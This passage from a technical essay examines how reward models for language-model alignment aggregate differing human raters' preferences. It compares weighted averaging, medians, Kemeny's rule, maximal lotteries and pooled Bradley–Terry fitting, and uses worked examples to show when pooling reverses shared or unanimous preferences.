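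The main argument for the rule is that it cannot ignore a small group, but this also lets three raters block an improvement that three thousand others want, which is the main argument against it. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs less compute, also objects on practical grounds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

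The worst-off rule needs the groups' rewards to share a zero point as well as a unit. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would fit its comparisons equally well, but that group would then hardly ever count as the worst off. Weighted averages need only a common unit, since a constant added to one rater's rewards raises the average for every response to the prompt equally.

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, finds a similar division in how a decision-maker combines experts' beliefs. A condition much like linearity leads to one fixed weighting of the experts. If the decision-maker instead dislikes uncertainty about which expert to trust, the rule uses a set of weightings and values each option by the weighting least favourable to it. When the set contains every possible weighting, all the weight goes to the expert most pessimistic about that option, so this becomes the worst-off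 rule.

### Majority vote as a median

Majority vote on a single disputed response keeps linearity but lacks richness. Suppose three raters disagree only about *a*, which they value at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. They vote between *a* and a lottery that gives the tactful reply with probability t and the insult otherwise. Everyone values this lottery at t. A majority votes for *a* when t is below 0.5 and for the lottery when t is above 0.5, so majority vote assigns *a* the median value, 0.5.

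Medians meet the weighted averaging requirement. At least half of each group values *a* at or below the higher of the two groups' medians, so at least half of the combined group does too, and the combined median cannot be higher. The same argument in reverse shows that it cannot fall below the lower median. (For a group of even size, the median is the midpoint of the two middle values, and a separate check shows that the result still holds.)

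But no fixed weights produce this rule. The median for each pair of raters is the midpoint of their two values, so all three raters would need equal weights. Equal weights would give a combined value of (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.53 for the three raters, but their median is 0.5.

Medians resist exaggeration, so the third rater could claim to value *a* at 1 instead of 0.9 without changing the median. The drawback is that sincere strong feelings don't change it either.

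With a second disputed reply, the rule no longer meets the averaging requirement. Raters x, y and z have a median of 0.8 for both *a* and *b*, so together they value the earlier lottery (5/18 for *a*, 13/18 for *b*) at 0.8. But rater x still values it at about 0.633, and so do y and z jointly, so the requirement is that all three together value it at about 0.633 too.

### Majorities that form a cycle

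A developer could instead hold a separate vote on each pair of replies. Each vote is strictly consistent, because the margins of two groups add. If *a* beats *b* by four votes in one group and ties in the other, it wins by four overall. But the results may not form an ordering. Suppose one rater ranks three replies *a*, *b*, *c*, another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. Two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*. To match these results, a reward model would need r(*a*) > r(*b*) > r(*c*) > r(*a*), which is impossible.

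Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2016), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules*, study rules whose results may cycle. They show that if such a rule is consistent, continuous, and treats all voters and all options alike, it must compare two options by adding up points from each voter, which depend on where that voter ranks the two options. Majority vote is the special case in which every comparison counts for one point. Consistency still leads to addition here, but the rule adds points for each comparison instead of a reward for each option.

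### Consistency about winners

In voting theory, "consistency" usually has a narrower meaning than it does here. H. Peyton Young's version, also called reinforcement, applies to rules that choose a set of winners from voters' rankings. If two separate groups of voters have at least one winner in common, the winners for the combined group must be exactly the common ones. Young proved in 1975 that the scoring rules are exactly the rules that satisfy reinforcement, treat all voters equally and all options equally, and meet a continuity condition. Under a scoring rule, each voter gives every option points based on its position in that voter's ranking, and the option with the most points wins.

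Continuity means roughly that enough copies of one group can decide the outcome against any fixed opposition, except for ties. Without continuity, the possible rules include composite ones, which use a second scoring rule to break ties left by the first, a third to break the remaining ties, and so on. Composite rules rank scoring rules rather than people. Ranking raters in tiers would violate both continuity and equal treatment, since no number of lower-ranked raters could outvote one higher-ranked rater.

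Reinforcement does not apply when two groups choose different winners, even if both rank *a* above *b*, but weak consistency does. Dai and Fleisig adapt voting theory's condition to reward models by replacing winners with reward gaps larger than some margin. Their version applies only when every sufficiently large subgroup agrees, whereas weak consistency requires agreement only between two groups that together make up the whole.

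Reinforcement also conflicts with majority rule. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule for choosing winners can both satisfy reinforcement and always select the Condorcet winner when there is one. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026), three options and electorates of at most nine voters are enough to produce the conflict.

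### Kemeny's rule

Young and Levenglick avoided the theorem by choosing whole rankings instead of winners. Kemeny's rule gives a ranking one point each time a voter agrees with it about a pair of options and takes one away each time a voter disagrees. The ranking with the most points wins. Reinforcement now requires that if two groups share any winning rankings, exactly those rankings win in the combined group. Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies reinforcement, treats all options alike, and meets a Condorcet condition for rankings. The main part of that condition is that no winning ranking may place an option immediately above another that a majority prefers to it.

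Kemeny's rule fails weak consistency, as an example with fifteen raters shows. Of the first ten, four rank the replies *a*, *c*, *b*, three rank them *c*, *b*, *a*, and three rank them *b*, *a*, *c*. Majorities of seven to three prefer *a* to *c* and *c* to *b*, and a majority of six to four prefers *b* to *a*. The ranking *a*, *c*, *b* wins with a score of 4 + 4 − 2 = 6, since no other ranking scores more than 2. Of the other five raters, three rank the replies *a*, *b*, *c* and two rank them *b*, *a*, *c*, so *a*, *b*, *c* wins. Both winning rankings place *a* above *b*. But among all fifteen raters, *b* beats *a* by eight votes to seven and beats *c* by the same margin, so the winning ranking is *b*, *a*, *c*.

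| Rule | First ten raters | Other five | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | *a*, *c*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| Kemeny's rule | *a*, *c*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* | *b*, *a*, *c* |
| Maximal lottery | 40% *a*, 40% *b*, 20% *c* | *a* for certain | *b* for certain |

Merging the two groups reversed the one preference they shared. This doesn't violate reinforcement, because the groups had chosen different rankings, but a rater from either group might still ask why it happened.

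Kemeny's rule is attractive because it extends majority vote to rankings and never produces a cycle. *Bivariate Scoring Rules* (Lederer, 2024) identifies two drawbacks. The rule ignores how far apart a voter places two options, and finding the winning ranking is computationally intractable. The second drawback is a serious obstacle when the options are all the responses a language model could write.

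Kemeny's rule is similar to the median. It chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) squares each distance before adding them, which makes the result behave more like a mean. Both rules satisfy reinforcement, so the choice between them depends on the other conditions.

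### Maximal lotteries

A third approach chooses a lottery over options. For each pair of options, let the margin M(*a*, *b*) be the number of voters who prefer *a* to *b* minus the number who prefer *b* to *a*. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every option is at least zero. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1.

For the first ten raters in the example, the maximal lottery gives *a* and *b* probability 0.4 each and *c* probability 0.2. Its expected margin is 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 against *a*, −0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 0 against *b*, and 0.4 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0 against *c*. Nothing beats this lottery on average, although for each single reply, a majority prefers some other reply.

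Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that two conditions single out maximal lotteries:

- Population-consistency: if two separate groups of voters both choose a lottery, their union must choose it too, though it may also choose others.
- Composition-consistency: if every voter ranks some options next to one another, as variants of a single option, their number must not affect the probability of anything else. The variants must divide their joint probability as they would if they were the only options.

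The second condition suits language models, which can write the same answer in many ways. Suppose a rule gives *a* and *b* half the probability each when only those two are available, and splits the probability two to one between *b* and a variant of it. When all three are available, the condition requires the rule to give one half to *a*, one third to *b* and one sixth to the variant.

Population-consistency is weaker than reinforcement and doesn't apply when groups choose different lotteries. In the fifteen-rater example, both groups give *a* at least as much probability as *b*, but the combined group gives *b* probability 1. This violates weak consistency if the probabilities are read as a ranking.

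The original theorem described electorates only by the share of voters holding each ranking. Brandl and Brandt extended it to finite numbers of voters, but their version still requires infinitely many possible options. If the number of options is finite and at least five, some other rules also satisfy both conditions, although the lotteries they choose are approximately maximal. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so the uniqueness result applies to it only approximately.

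### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that doesn't use a reward model. Instead, a model predicts the probability P(*a*, *b*) that a rater prefers response *a* to response *b*. Training then looks for a language model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any competitor. The expected margin per voter between two responses is P(*a*, *b*) − P(*b*, *a*) = 2P(*a*, *b*) − 1, so winning at least half the time means having an expected margin of at least zero, which is the defining property of a maximal lottery. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues prove that this method and several variants approximate maximal lotteries.

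The theorem about weighted averages does not apply to maximal lotteries, because they are not reward functions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this an advantage when majority preferences form a cycle, which no reward function can represent. With cyclic preferences, a reward model may give one response a slightly higher reward by chance, and training then favours that response. A maximal lottery instead spreads its probability across the cycle.

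Choosing a language model's response at random is less objectionable than choosing the winner of an election that way. Brandl and colleagues concede that choosing a president by lottery would be highly controversial, but they consider randomization more acceptable for small decisions that recur often. Language models already sample their responses, and many users ask them similar questions.

### Responses in proportion to the population

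Maximal lotteries do little to represent minorities when there are only two options. In the original wedding vote, seven raters preferred *a* and three preferred *b*, so the maximal lottery always gives *a*. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the same happens with any majority above 50%, however small, and that a tiny shift the other way reverses the result completely. Standard RLHF does the same if nothing restrains its optimization.

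They instead propose population-proportional alignment. If a share w of raters rank a response first, its probability must be at least α × w, where α is positive, at most 1, and may depend on the raters' preferences. A second condition limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, so that only a group containing everyone could secure its favourite response with certainty.

Random dictatorship satisfies both conditions. It picks a rater at random and gives that rater's favourite response, so *a* would appear 70% of the time. It also meets the averaging requirement, applied to probabilities instead of rewards. For groups of seven and three, the combined probabilities are 0.7 times the first group's plus 0.3 times the second's. This average uses only the raters' favourite responses, not the rewards they give to every response.

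Pairwise comparisons don't always reveal those favourites. If half the raters rank three responses *a*, *b*, *c* and half rank them *c*, *b*, *a*, every comparison splits evenly, just as it would if half ranked them *b*, *a*, *c* and half *c*, *a*, *b*. Yet *a* is the favourite of half the raters in the first population and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which populations could have produced the data and choose a policy that fits those populations. The data do limit how many raters can favour a response. If a share w of raters rank it first, it must win at least that share of every comparison it enters, so w can't exceed its lowest win rate.

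Proportionality gives minorities a share of the responses without letting them block the majority. But it considers only first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second may get no guaranteed probability. It also means knowingly giving many users an answer they like less. On a question of fact, where the dissenting raters are wrong, giving their answer a 30% share would be hard to defend.

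### What singles out weighted averaging

Weighted averaging follows from several assumptions together. Each group must have one reward function and rank lotteries by that function's expected value, an assumption that MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning both avoid. Consistency must apply to every pair of lotteries, whereas reinforcement and population-consistency apply only when two groups choose the same outcome. The theorem also needs minimal agreement and richness (strong richness for rules with tiers), because otherwise rules such as the median remain possible.

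Unlike the results about scoring rules, Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries, this theorem does not assume that raters are treated equally, so it is the relevant one for a developer who wants some raters to count for more. Such a developer also has fewer ways to avoid the theorem than the variety of alternatives suggests, because training a language model to maximize the expected value of a single reward already ranks lotteries linearly, whatever the raters think about gambles.

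## Whether reward-model training satisfies the requirement

Developers usually pool all the raters' comparisons and fit one reward model, without averaging the raters' rewards. For single responses, pooling meets the consistency requirement, called separability when it applies to datasets, if each response has its own free reward and every pair of responses gets the same number of comparisons. Otherwise, pooling can reverse a preference that two groups of raters share, or even one that every rater holds.

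### When every pair gets equally many comparisons

Suppose each pair of responses gets n comparisons, and let W(i) be the number that response i wins. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to r_i to zero gives

W(i) = n × Σ σ(r_i − r_j),

where the sum runs over all the other responses j. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If r_i is greater than r_k, then i has the higher predicted win rate against every third response, and more than half the predicted wins when i meets k. So W(i) is greater than W(k), and ranking by reward is the same as ranking by wins, which is the Borda count. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, credit this result for reward models to Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved it in work on preferences that depend on hidden context.

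If group A compares every pair 10 times and group B compares every pair 30 times, the pooled data contain 40 comparisons of each pair, and each response's total wins are the sum of its wins in the two groups. A response with at least as many wins as another in both groups has at least as many overall, and strictly more if it has strictly more in either group. The pooled ranking of single responses is therefore strictly consistent.

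The sizes of the rewards are a different matter. Suppose group A's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 3, 1 and 0 for responses *a*, *b* and *c*, and group B's follow it with rewards of 6, 2 and 0. The two groups have identical preferences, even over lotteries, since both place *b* exactly a third of the way from *c* to *a*. Group B simply answers more decisively. With equally many comparisons from each group, and enough of them for win shares to match probabilities, the data look like this:

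| Pair | Group A | Group B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* beats *b* | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.931 |
| *a* beats *c* | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.975 |
| *b* beats *c* | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.806 |

Fix the reward of *c* at 0. The conditions for *a* and *b* are then

σ(r_a − r_b) + σ(r_a) = 0.931 + 0.975 = 1.906

σ(r_b − r_a) + σ(r_b) = 0.069 + 0.806 = 0.875

and the solution is r_a ≈ 3.92 and r_b ≈ 1.39. The pooled model places *b* 35.5% of the way from *c* to *a*, although both groups place it at 33.3%. Now take a lottery that gives *a* with probability 0.34 and *c* otherwise. Group A values it at 1.02, against 1 for *b*, and group B values it at 2.04, against 2. Both prefer the lottery. The pooled model values it at 1.33, against 1.39 for *b*.

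So even in the favourable case, pooling is consistent only when comparing single responses, and it does not produce a weighted average. The error is small, but language models are trained on expected reward, so comparisons between lotteries affect what they learn.

### When groups compare different pairs

Equal coverage is rare in practice, because raters see whatever pairs the developer happens to be collecting that week. Suppose two groups judge responses *x* and *y* only against a third response, *z*, whose reward is fixed at 0. Each reward is then the log-odds of beating *z*:

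| | *x* beats *z* | *y* beats *z* | Reward of *x* | Reward of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9 of 10 | 80 of 100 | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Group B | 20 of 100 | 1 of 10 | −ln 4 ≈ −1.39 | −ln 9 ≈ −2.20 |
| Pooled | 29 of 110 | 81 of 110 | ln(29/81) ≈ −1.03 | ln(81/29) ≈ 1.03 |

Both groups put *x* above *y* by 0.81, but the pooled fit puts *y* above *x* by 2.05. This is Simpson's paradox. It arises because group A likes both responses much more than group B does, and group A made most of the judgements of *y* while group B made most of the judgements of *x*.

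The theorem allows each rater or group only one weight. But in this example, group A made 10 of the 110 comparisons involving *x* and 100 of the 110 involving *y*, so its weight is 1/11 for *x* and 10/11 for *y*. Giving the groups equal weight on both pairs would fix this example. The win shares would be (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 for *x* and (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45 for *y*, which keeps *x* ahead by 0.40 in log-odds.

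Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied models in which the probability of preferring one option to another is a function F of the difference between their rewards. They proved that fitting such a model by maximum likelihood violates separability whenever F is strictly increasing, differentiable and strictly log-concave (its logarithm curves downwards). These conditions hold for the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the logistic curve, and the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal curve.

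Their counterexample has two datasets. In both, *a* beats *c* by 6 to 4. In the first, *c* also beats *b* by 100 to 1, and in the second, *b* also beats *a* by 100 to 1. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to either dataset puts *a* above *c* by ln(6/4) ≈ 0.41. In the combined data, *a* beats *c* by 12 to 8, while *c* beats *b* and *b* beats *a* by 100 to 1 each. By symmetry, the fitted gap between *c* and *b* equals the gap between *b* and *a*. Call this gap t. The fit matches *c*'s expected wins to its actual 8 + 100 = 108, so 101σ(t) + 20σ(2t) = 108, which gives t ≈ 1.95. The combined fit therefore puts *c* above *a* by 2t ≈ 3.9.

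Noothigattu and colleagues call this behaviour sensible because the combined data contain a strong chain of preferences from *c* to *b* to *a*, and only a slight preference for *a* over *c*, which should give way. This reasoning is right if both datasets come from the same judge, or from instruments measuring the same thing. It is harder to defend for two groups of people with different values. The first dataset, fitted alone, puts *a* above *b* by about 5, and the second puts *b* above *a* by about 4.6. If those fits are right, the groups disagree strongly about *a* and *b*, but nobody asked the first group to compare them. The chain joins one group's opinion of *c* and *b* to the other group's opinion of *b* and *a*, so it may not describe anyone's preferences.

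When Noothigattu and colleagues drew random pairs of datasets with three options and equal coverage, the Thurstone–Mosteller model violated separability in about 1.5% of them. The rate was higher with more options. The Bradley–Terry model would never fail this test, because with equal coverage it ranks options by their wins. Noothigattu and colleagues did not report a rate for unequal coverage.

Scoring each option by its wins minus its losses satisfies separability whatever the coverage. In their *Author Response* to reviewers, Noothigattu and colleagues mention this rule and state that every separable rule is a variant of it, but they do not recommend it. In their first dataset, the rule gives *c* a score of 97 and *a* a score of 2, although *a* won its direct contest with *c*, because *c* met the weak option *b* 101 times. Under this rule, a response could rise in the ranking just because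 the developer kept pairing it with bad ones. Noothigattu and colleagues also suggest that fitting the model after rescaling the counts, so that all pairs appear equally often, might satisfy a stronger condition about unanimous preferences, but they warn that this could do harm in other cases.

### When responses share features

A real reward model cannot set the reward for each response independently. It computes features of the response, and responses with similar features get similar rewards. This is a second way for groups of raters to have different weights on different questions.

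The algebra is clearest with squared loss. Suppose raters report how much better one response is than another, as a number s, and the model predicts s as θ · φ, where φ is the difference between the two responses' features and θ is a list of coefficients. Least squares requires Hθ = g, where H is the sum of φφᵀ over all comparisons and g is the sum of sφ. The matrix H, called the information matrix, records how much the comparisons reveal about each feature. Both H and g simply add when two groups merge. Since g_A = H_A θ_A and g_B = H_B θ_B, the pooled estimate is

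θ = (H_A + H_B)⁻¹ (H_A θ_A + H_B θ_B).

This is an average, but the weights are matrices instead of numbers.

Let the two features be warmth and detail. Group A mostly compared responses that differ in warmth, so H_A is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. Group B mostly compared responses that differ in detail, so H_B is diagonal with entries 1 and 10. Group A's coefficients are (1, 0) and group B's are (2, 1). Then

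H_A θ_A + H_B θ_B = (10, 0) + (2, 10) = (12, 10).

Since H_A + H_B is diagonal with both entries equal to 11, the pooled coefficients are (12/11, 10/11) ≈ (1.09, 0.91). Group A has 10/11 of the weight on warmth and 1/11 of the weight on detail.

Now compare a reply that is warmer by 0.5 and less detailed by 0.9 with its rival, rather like the short reply to the wedding question:

- Group A prefers it by 0.5 × 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.5.
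- Group B prefers it by 0.5 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1.
- The pooled model prefers the rival by 0.9 × 0.91 − 0.5 × 1.09 ≈ 0.27.

No weighted average of (1, 0) and (2, 1) has a warmth coefficient of 1.09 and a detail coefficient of 0.91. Every such average lies on the line between the two points, where a warmth coefficient of 1.09 goes with a detail coefficient of 0.09.

The problem disappears when H_B is k times H_A. The same formula then gives a pooled estimate of (θ_A + kθ_B)/(1 + k), which is a weighted average of the kind the theorem describes. With squared loss, a developer can therefore get consistency by showing every group the same mix of comparisons. Each group's weight is then its number of comparisons.

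With the Bradley–Terry loss, showing everyone the same mix is not enough, because two groups who judge identical pairs can still have information matrices of different shapes. The curvature of the loss weights each comparison by q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of the choice, so the information depends on the answers as well as the questions. An even split has a weight of 0.25, and a 90–10 split has a weight of 0.09. This is why the decisive group B in the first example distorted the pooled rewards.

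### A preference that every rater shares

Consistency implies Pareto optimality. If every rater prefers *a* to *b*, strict consistency extends that preference to groups of two, then three, and eventually everyone. Reversing a unanimous preference is therefore the clearest violation of consistency.

When each option's reward can be set independently, maximum likelihood respects broad agreement. Noothigattu and colleagues showed this for cases where *a* wins more often than it loses against *b*, and has more wins and fewer losses than *b* against every other option. If a fit put *b* above *a*, swapping their rewards would raise the likelihood, so that fit cannot be the best. They also proved that adding a comparison that *a* wins against *b* can never lower *a* relative to any other option, so a rater who honestly prefers *a* cannot hurt its position by saying so.

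Linear rewards lose the first of these guarantees. Ge and colleagues prove this with six responses described by two features. Three are well separated and each of the others is a near-copy of one of them. The table uses a copying distance of 0.01 and shows the rewards of two kinds of rater, together with a Bradley–Terry fit to all their pairwise comparisons:

| Response | Features | 60% of raters | 40% of raters | Pooled fit |
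|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.54 |
| *a′* | (1.99, 1) | 5.99 | −1.99 | 0.54 |
| *b* | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.27 |
| *b′* | (0.99, 1) | 4.99 | −0.99 | 0.27 |
| *c′* | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.003 |
| *c* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every rater prefers *c′* to *c*, but the fit ranks *c* above *c′*. Without the copies, only *a*, *b* and *c* remain. The majority ranks them in that order and the minority ranks them in reverse, so every pair splits 60–40. By symmetry, the fitted gap between *a* and *b* equals the gap between *b* and *c*. If this gap is t, the condition for *a* is σ(t) + σ(2t) = 1.2, which gives t ≈ 0.27. A linear reward produces these values with a coefficient of 0.27 on the first feature and 0 on the second. Adding the copies back barely changes those coefficients. The fit therefore gives *c′* a lower reward than *c*, because *c′* is slightly worse on the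 first feature and better only on the second, which has almost no weight.

*c′* would rank above *c* only if the second coefficient were more than twice the first. That would distort the large gaps between *c* and the responses *a* and *b*. The loss is far more sensitive to those gaps, and misranking two nearly identical responses barely increases it.

Ge and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any convex, nondecreasing loss that can fall below its value at a tie, and with strictly convex losses more generally. Their printed proof gives the majority the coefficients (1, 1), which do not produce the ranking the proof needs, but a larger second coefficient, such as the 4 used in the table, fixes this. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) also note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the error can be corrected.

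Collecting more comparisons does not prevent this failure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulated this construction with a 60–40 split, noisy answers and between 5 and 2,000 comparisons of each pair, repeating each setting 30 times. The linear Bradley–Terry model reversed the unanimous preference more often as the data grew, and did so in all 30 runs at 2,000 comparisons per pair. The simulation confirms the theorem, but it does not show how common such failures are, because the responses were chosen to cause one.

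Taking a majority vote on each pair before training does not help either. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality. They propose a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response that beats the most others in majority votes, chosen from those that some linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This rule guarantees Pareto optimality and matches the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can produce that ranking. However, they show that it violates separability, so it would not satisfy a developer who wants agreement between groups to be preserved when the groups are merged.

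### Richer rewards and better comparisons

Replacing a linear reward with a larger model does not guarantee that it will fit the preferences all raters share. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, even when the raters' own preferences are linear. For degree d, the counterexample uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses (8 for a quadratic, 14 for a cubic) and three raters, two of whom agree completely.

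Their proof places two responses very close together and arranges the rest so that a linear function achieves the lowest loss that any rewards could achieve. There are enough responses that no other polynomial of that degree takes the same values on all of them, so the linear function is the best polynomial, and it ranks the two close responses in the wrong order. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters, using a number of responses that grows with the cube of the layer's width.

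In both proofs, the number of responses grows faster than the model's size. If the set of responses is fixed and the model keeps growing, it can eventually set each response's reward independently. Language models can write far more responses than any reward model has parameters, so the proofs use the relevant limit. However, the two responses in the pair that fails may be so close that no user would care about the difference. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that their results extend to deep networks and transformers, the architecture of actual reward models.

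They also explain the failure in terms of a budget. When raters disagree about a pair, large rewards in either direction increase the training loss, so disagreement limits the overall size of the coefficients. Frequent comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, then have the most influence over how the model uses this budget. An explicit limit on the size of the coefficients can have the same effect even with only one rater.

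This suggests changing the comparisons instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards respect every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that nobody compared, if the feature differences in the data are spread evenly over all directions and have equal lengths. An even spread of directions is not enough on its own. A developer can easily equalize the lengths by rescaling each feature difference before computing the loss, but evening out the directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more.

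With the Bradley–Terry loss, this ideal dataset gives more than Pareto optimality. Let rater i's preferences follow a vector v_i of length 1, and let s_i(φ) be 1 if the rater prefers the response on the positive side of the feature difference φ, and −1 otherwise. The loss on one comparison can be split in two:

−ln σ(s_i θ · φ) = ln(2 cosh(θ · φ/2)) − s_i θ · φ/2.

The first term does not involve the rater. Averaged over all directions, it depends only on the length of θ. In the second term, the average of s_i(φ)φ over all directions must point along v_i, by symmetry, and its length is some constant κ that is the same for every rater. The average loss is therefore

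G(length of θ) − (κ/2) θ · v̄,

where v̄ is the average of the raters' vectors. Whatever the length of θ, the loss is lowest when θ points the same way as v̄. So the pooled reward is, up to its scale, a plain average of the raters' rewards, once each has been scaled to length 1. Merging two groups adds their vectors, and the result is strictly consistent even about lotteries (unless the vectors cancel out completely). Pooling behaves as the theorem requires when the comparisons are uniform enough, though here the common unit is a length in feature space instead of a pair of responses that everyone ranks the same way.

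Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority preferences can still lose under this ideal dataset. They doubt this is a defect, because an average shifts gradually where majority rule would switch abruptly.

A richer model might also uncover new conflicts between raters. Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's excess loss, which is how far it falls short of predicting the pooled choices perfectly, into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. Agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that no single set of rewards can reproduce, such as cycles. They prove that as features become finer, embedding loss cannot rise and a lower bound on agreement cost cannot fall.

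In the main example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next in two-thirds of comparisons. A model given only one feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third. A model given both features can distinguish all three but still cannot reproduce the cycle.

They tested this on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the number of dimensions grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Richer features don't necessarily make aggregation worse, because a model can ignore the extra features, so its best achievable loss is never higher than before. In the cycle example, both models do best by giving all three responses the same reward, which gives them the same total loss. The finer features only move that loss from embedding loss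 to agreement cost. Where each representation refines the last, as in the synthetic data, any rise in the total must come from imperfect fitting. A cycle doesn't necessarily break consistency either, because with equal coverage and unconstrained rewards, pooling ranks responses by wins whether or not majorities form a cycle.

### How often real data show reversals

Nasipuri and colleagues measured reversals on real rankings. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions, which gave 2,000 statements, and described each statement by 768 features from a pretrained text encoder. They then fitted linear rewards by several methods and counted how many preferences each one reversed:

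| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least total adjustment | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least adjustment plus a penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The last two methods are linear programs, optimisation problems with linear constraints that computers solve efficiently. Each response's reward is a linear part plus its own adjustment. The program minimises the total adjustment needed for the rewards to match every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. New responses have no adjustment, so the model scores them with the linear part alone, and the table shows that part's errors. The last row's method therefore also penalises the linear part for each preference it gets wrong.

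The improvement is large, but the rates were measured on the same preferences that the programs were told to satisfy, so they do not show how well the methods predict new ones. The majority figures also need careful interpretation because, as Noothigattu and colleagues point out, no rule can always satisfy both separability and majority consistency. A reward model that reverses 23% of majority preferences might be perfectly consistent between groups, and a method that enforces majority preferences cannot guarantee this consistency.

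The 2.24% figure is more relevant because a reversed unanimous preference always breaks strict consistency. But it comes from a single dataset, with groups of five and features that stayed fixed during training. Developers usually train the features too, which could lower the rate.

None of the studies discussed here, including the one by Nasipuri and colleagues, measured how often merging two groups of raters reverses a preference the groups share. In a simple experiment, a developer could split the raters into two groups by country or employer, train one reward model on each group and a third on all the raters, and count the pairs on which the first two models agree and the third does not. Retraining on the same data can also flip near-ties by chance, so the count would need a baseline from repeated training runs.

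### Fitting raters separately

The theorem suggests a more direct remedy, which is to fit a reward function to each rater's comparisons, put the functions on a common scale, and average them with fixed weights. In the example with *x*, *y* and *z*, equal weights give *x* a reward of (2.20 − 1.39)/2 ≈ 0.41 and *y* a reward of −0.41, so *x* still scores higher by 0.81. In the example with warmth and detail, equal weights give coefficients of (1.5, 0.5), and the warmer reply scores higher by 0.3. Any other positive weights would also preserve the shared preference.

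Something close to this has already been done outside language models. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a 2019 project in which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues helped a food rescue charity decide where to send donations. They fitted a separate model to each stakeholder's comparisons and combined the models' predictions by Borda count. A 2020 project on kidney exchange, led by Rachel Freedman, instead pooled everyone's comparisons of hypothetical patients. Noothigattu and colleagues remark that researchers usually pool comparisons to improve statistical accuracy, but that pooling undermines the reasoning behind the model, which is that the comparisons come from one person with an imprecise sense of each option's value.

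Fitting raters separately loses precision when their comparisons cover the questions unevenly. With squared loss and the same mix of comparisons for every rater, the average of the separate estimates equals the pooled estimate, so no precision is lost. To see the effect of uneven coverage, suppose each reported number in the warmth and detail example has a random error with variance 1. Group A's estimate for detail then has variance 1, and group B's has variance 1/10. Their equal-weight average has variance (1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.275, compared with 1/11 ≈ 0.091 for the pooled estimate. Matching the pooled precision would take about three times as many comparisons.

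Pooling is more precise because it relies on whichever group has more data about each feature. If the raters were instruments measuring the same quantity, pooling would be the best method, and the reversal in the example would correct group A's poor estimate. But when raters have different values, the extra precision comes from letting group B decide how much weight everyone gives to detail.

Fitting a separate model to each rater also requires a minimum amount of data. A linear model with 768 features needs at least 768 comparisons from each rater to determine every coefficient. When each response has its own free reward, Noothigattu and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry fit is unique only if the comparisons link all the responses, and finite only if, within each linked set, a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. A rater who never contradicts a strict ranking fails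 the second condition, because the top response never loses. Pukdee and colleagues find that how quickly the fit improves with more data depends on two factors, one of which is how well the comparisons connect the responses. Dividing InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts among about 40 raters would give each rater roughly 800 prompts.

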